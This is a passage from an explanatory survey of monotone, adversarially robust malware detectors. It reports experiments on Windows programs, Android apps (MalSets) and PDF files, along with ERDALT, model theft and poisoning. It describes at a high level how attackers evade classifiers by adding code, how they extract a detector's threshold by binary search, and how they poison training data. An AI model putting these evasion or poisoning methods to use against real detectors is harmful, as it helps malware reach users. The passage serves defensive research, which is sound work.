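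The paper's proof builds the new features from the score instead of the verdict. It assumes that permitted transformations never lower the score, but the definition of robustness only requires a score above the threshold to stay above it. Building the features from the verdict avoids the extra assumption.

The result means that developers lose nothing in principle by considering only monotone detectors, because the most accurate robust detector has a monotone equivalent. But it does not show how to find that detector, because the construction starts from an existing robust detector.

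### Experiments with hand-picked features

Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs whose values are hard to lower without access to the source code. These include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs that someone has removed a signature. For comparison, they used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, many of whose values an attacker can lower.

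The training set had 12,000 malicious programs from 120 families and 12,000 benign ones. The test set had 55,000 malicious programs from 550 families and 4,611 benign ones. The robustness test ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files that the detector had caught, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. The attacks alter a program without changing its behaviour and use only the detector's output. In the table, robustness is the share of the 200 files that the detector still caught under all eight attacks. ROC AUC is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 50%.

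| Model | ROC AUC, 40 features | ROC AUC, EMBER | Robustness, 40 features | Robustness, EMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 89.9% | 91.6% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Monotone network | 69.0% | 87.4% | 100% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 92.7% | 100% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 96.2% | 98.5% | 81.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7% | 88.6% | 93.5% | 0% |

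With the 40 features, the monotone and ordinary networks both resisted every attack, but the ordinary network was far more accurate. The random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, was more accurate still and let only three of the 200 files through. Gimenez and colleagues consider it the best compromise. Most of the robustness to these eight attacks came from choosing features that are hard to lower. Monotonicity adds protection against untried attacks, but the experiment could not measure that protection. A classifier that resisted every attack on the 200 files could still have a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

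The monotone network has a low ROC AUC of 69.0%, possibly because benign programs often have more sections and imported functions than malware, and the network cannot treat a high count as a sign that a program is benign. Gimenez and colleagues did not test this explanation.

With EMBER, monotonicity made the network less robust. Attacks can lower many EMBER features, such as the share of a particular character. Lowering a feature can never raise a monotone network's score, though it might sometimes raise an ordinary network's.

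The guarantee for the 40 features also depends on a judgement about what attackers can do. An attacker with the malware's source code can remove an imported function and rewrite the program to work without it. Gimenez and colleagues say developers must update the analysis as attackers' abilities change.

### ERDALT: learning monotone features from attacks

Choosing features by hand takes expertise, so Gimenez and colleagues also designed a network, ERDALT, that learns monotone features from examples of attacks. For each example, they subtract the original program's features from the altered program's. Replacing one CreateFile call with CreateFileEx gives −1 for CreateFile, +1 for CreateFileEx and 0 for every other feature.

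ERDALT's first layer computes weighted sums of the features, and the layers above it are monotone. Training pushes the first layer to turn every change an attacker can make to the features into numbers that are zero or positive. For example, if an attacker replaces a CreateFile call with an equivalent call, a sum that counts both calls meets this requirement because −1 + 1 = 0, but a sum that counts only CreateFile falls by 1 and violates it.

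By Proposition 3, ERDALT is robust if the set of feature differences that transformations can cause is finite and known during training. If an attacker applies several transformations, the features change by the sum of their differences. The first layer is linear, so its output changes by a sum of non-negative numbers, and the monotone layers above it cannot lower the score.

In practice, the conditions do not hold, so ERDALT's robustness can be measured but is not guaranteed. Gimenez and colleagues had 1,033 examples of attacks, and a new attack may change the features in a way that none of them did. Training penalises negative outputs but may not eliminate them. The same transformation can also affect programs differently. Adding 1,000 other characters cuts the share of "x" from 10% to 5% in a file with 1,000 characters, but only to 9.9% in one with 100,000.

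| Method, with EMBER features | ROC AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| First layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| Monotone layers only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| ERDALT (both) | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| ERDALT, also trained on attacked files | 85.5% | 100% |
| Selected features, random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| Selected features, monotone boosted trees | 86.7% | 100% |

Both parts of ERDALT help, and together they made the network more accurate and more robust than an ordinary one. But a simpler method did better. It deletes every feature that any of the example attacks lowered and trains a random forest on the rest. The forest is not monotone, so an attacker might still evade it by raising the remaining features. Monotone trees prevent this but cut the ROC AUC to 86.7%.

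### A smaller loss of accuracy on Android

In *More Is Never Less* (2026), Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro study how to reduce the drawbacks of monotonicity. Their detectors classify Android apps by strings extracted from them, such as the permissions they request and the functions they call. An attacker can copy code from benign apps into a malicious one, which adds strings without removing any.

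Their detector, MalSets, has three steps:

1. A general-purpose text model and a small network turn each string into 200 numbers.
2. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps the largest number that any string produced.
3. It adds up these maxima, using weights that cannot be negative.

If two strings produce (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), the maxima are 0.9 and 0.4. A third string that produces (0.3, 0.3) leaves both maxima unchanged, and no added string can lower a maximum. Only the weights in the last step need a constraint, so the network in the first step can have negative weights, which lets it interpret strings more flexibly.

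Herzog and colleagues trained on apps from 2021 and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, retraining each month on 400 newly labelled apps. They used five attacks, which could add up to 100 pieces of code to each app, and did not train on the attacked apps. The strongest attack uses full knowledge of the model and always adds the piece that lowers the score most. The table gives F1 scores.

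| Detector | F1 without attacks | F1 under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 0.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Standard network | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Standard network, non-negative weights | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 2.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 |

No attack evaded a monotone detector. Monotonicity reduced the F1 score of MalSets by about a fifth, that of the trees by more than a third and that of the standard network by almost two-thirds. When attacked apps entered the monthly training data, the unconstrained version recovered to 36.7, nearly level with MalSets. It fell to 30.3 if the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident enough not to send the app to analysts for labelling.

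Much of the earlier loss came from older detectors reading only a fixed list of 10,000 strings. For 32% of the malware, some benign app had every feature that these detectors could see in the malware, so a monotone detector could not flag the malware without also flagging that app. When the detector reads every string, this share falls to 3%.

MalSets does not protect against an attacker who removes or disguises malicious strings, and Herzog and colleagues tested it on only one collection of apps.

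### Local robustness for PDF files

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) instead uses training to make neural networks locally robust around known files. The networks read the same kind of features as SL2013. Distance from a known file is the number of main branches of its object tree that the attacker changes. At a distance of one, the attacker may insert anything into any one of 42 branches, or delete anything from one. Inserting pages alone can switch on up to 1,195 features.

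For three robustness properties, a verifier proved that the best network classified an average of 92.27% of 3,416 malicious test files correctly under every change the property permits. The network's accuracy was 99.74%. Its false positive rate was 0.56%, compared with 4% for the classifier that read only eight conserved features.

This network can withstand some deletions, which a monotone detector is not guaranteed to do. However, the network's guarantee is local, so it does not cover larger changes or files that the verifier has not checked. A monotone detector's guarantee covers any number of additions to any file it flags, including files unlike the training data.

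Training for these limited properties also made other attacks harder. One automated attack, which could change any part of a file, needed up to 21 times as many edits to evade the verified network as to evade the comparison networks.

### Model theft and poisoned training data

Knowing that a detector is monotone helps an attacker copy it. If the detector flags a program, the attacker knows that it also flags every program with the same features and more. Suppose a detector flags programs that open more than some secret number of files, between 0 and 1,023. An attacker who knows the detector is monotone can find the number with ten queries, halving the range each time. Without that knowledge, the attacker would have to test every value to be sure.

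*Stolen Risks of Models with Security Properties* (Qin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) measures how vulnerable models are to this kind of theft when they satisfy one of four security properties, including monotonicity. It also proposes BoundaryFuzz, a defence that adds a privacy requirement to training. An attacker with a stolen copy of a monotone detector still can't evade it by adding features, but can use the copy to find which features are worth removing.

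Monotonicity also does not prevent poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data. Herzog and colleagues warn that attackers could add malicious features to benign apps. If these apps are labelled benign in the training data, the detector cannot learn to flag malware with those features without also flagging the apps. An ordinary detector could use other features to tell them apart, but a monotone detector cannot treat the apps' extra benign features as evidence that they are benign.
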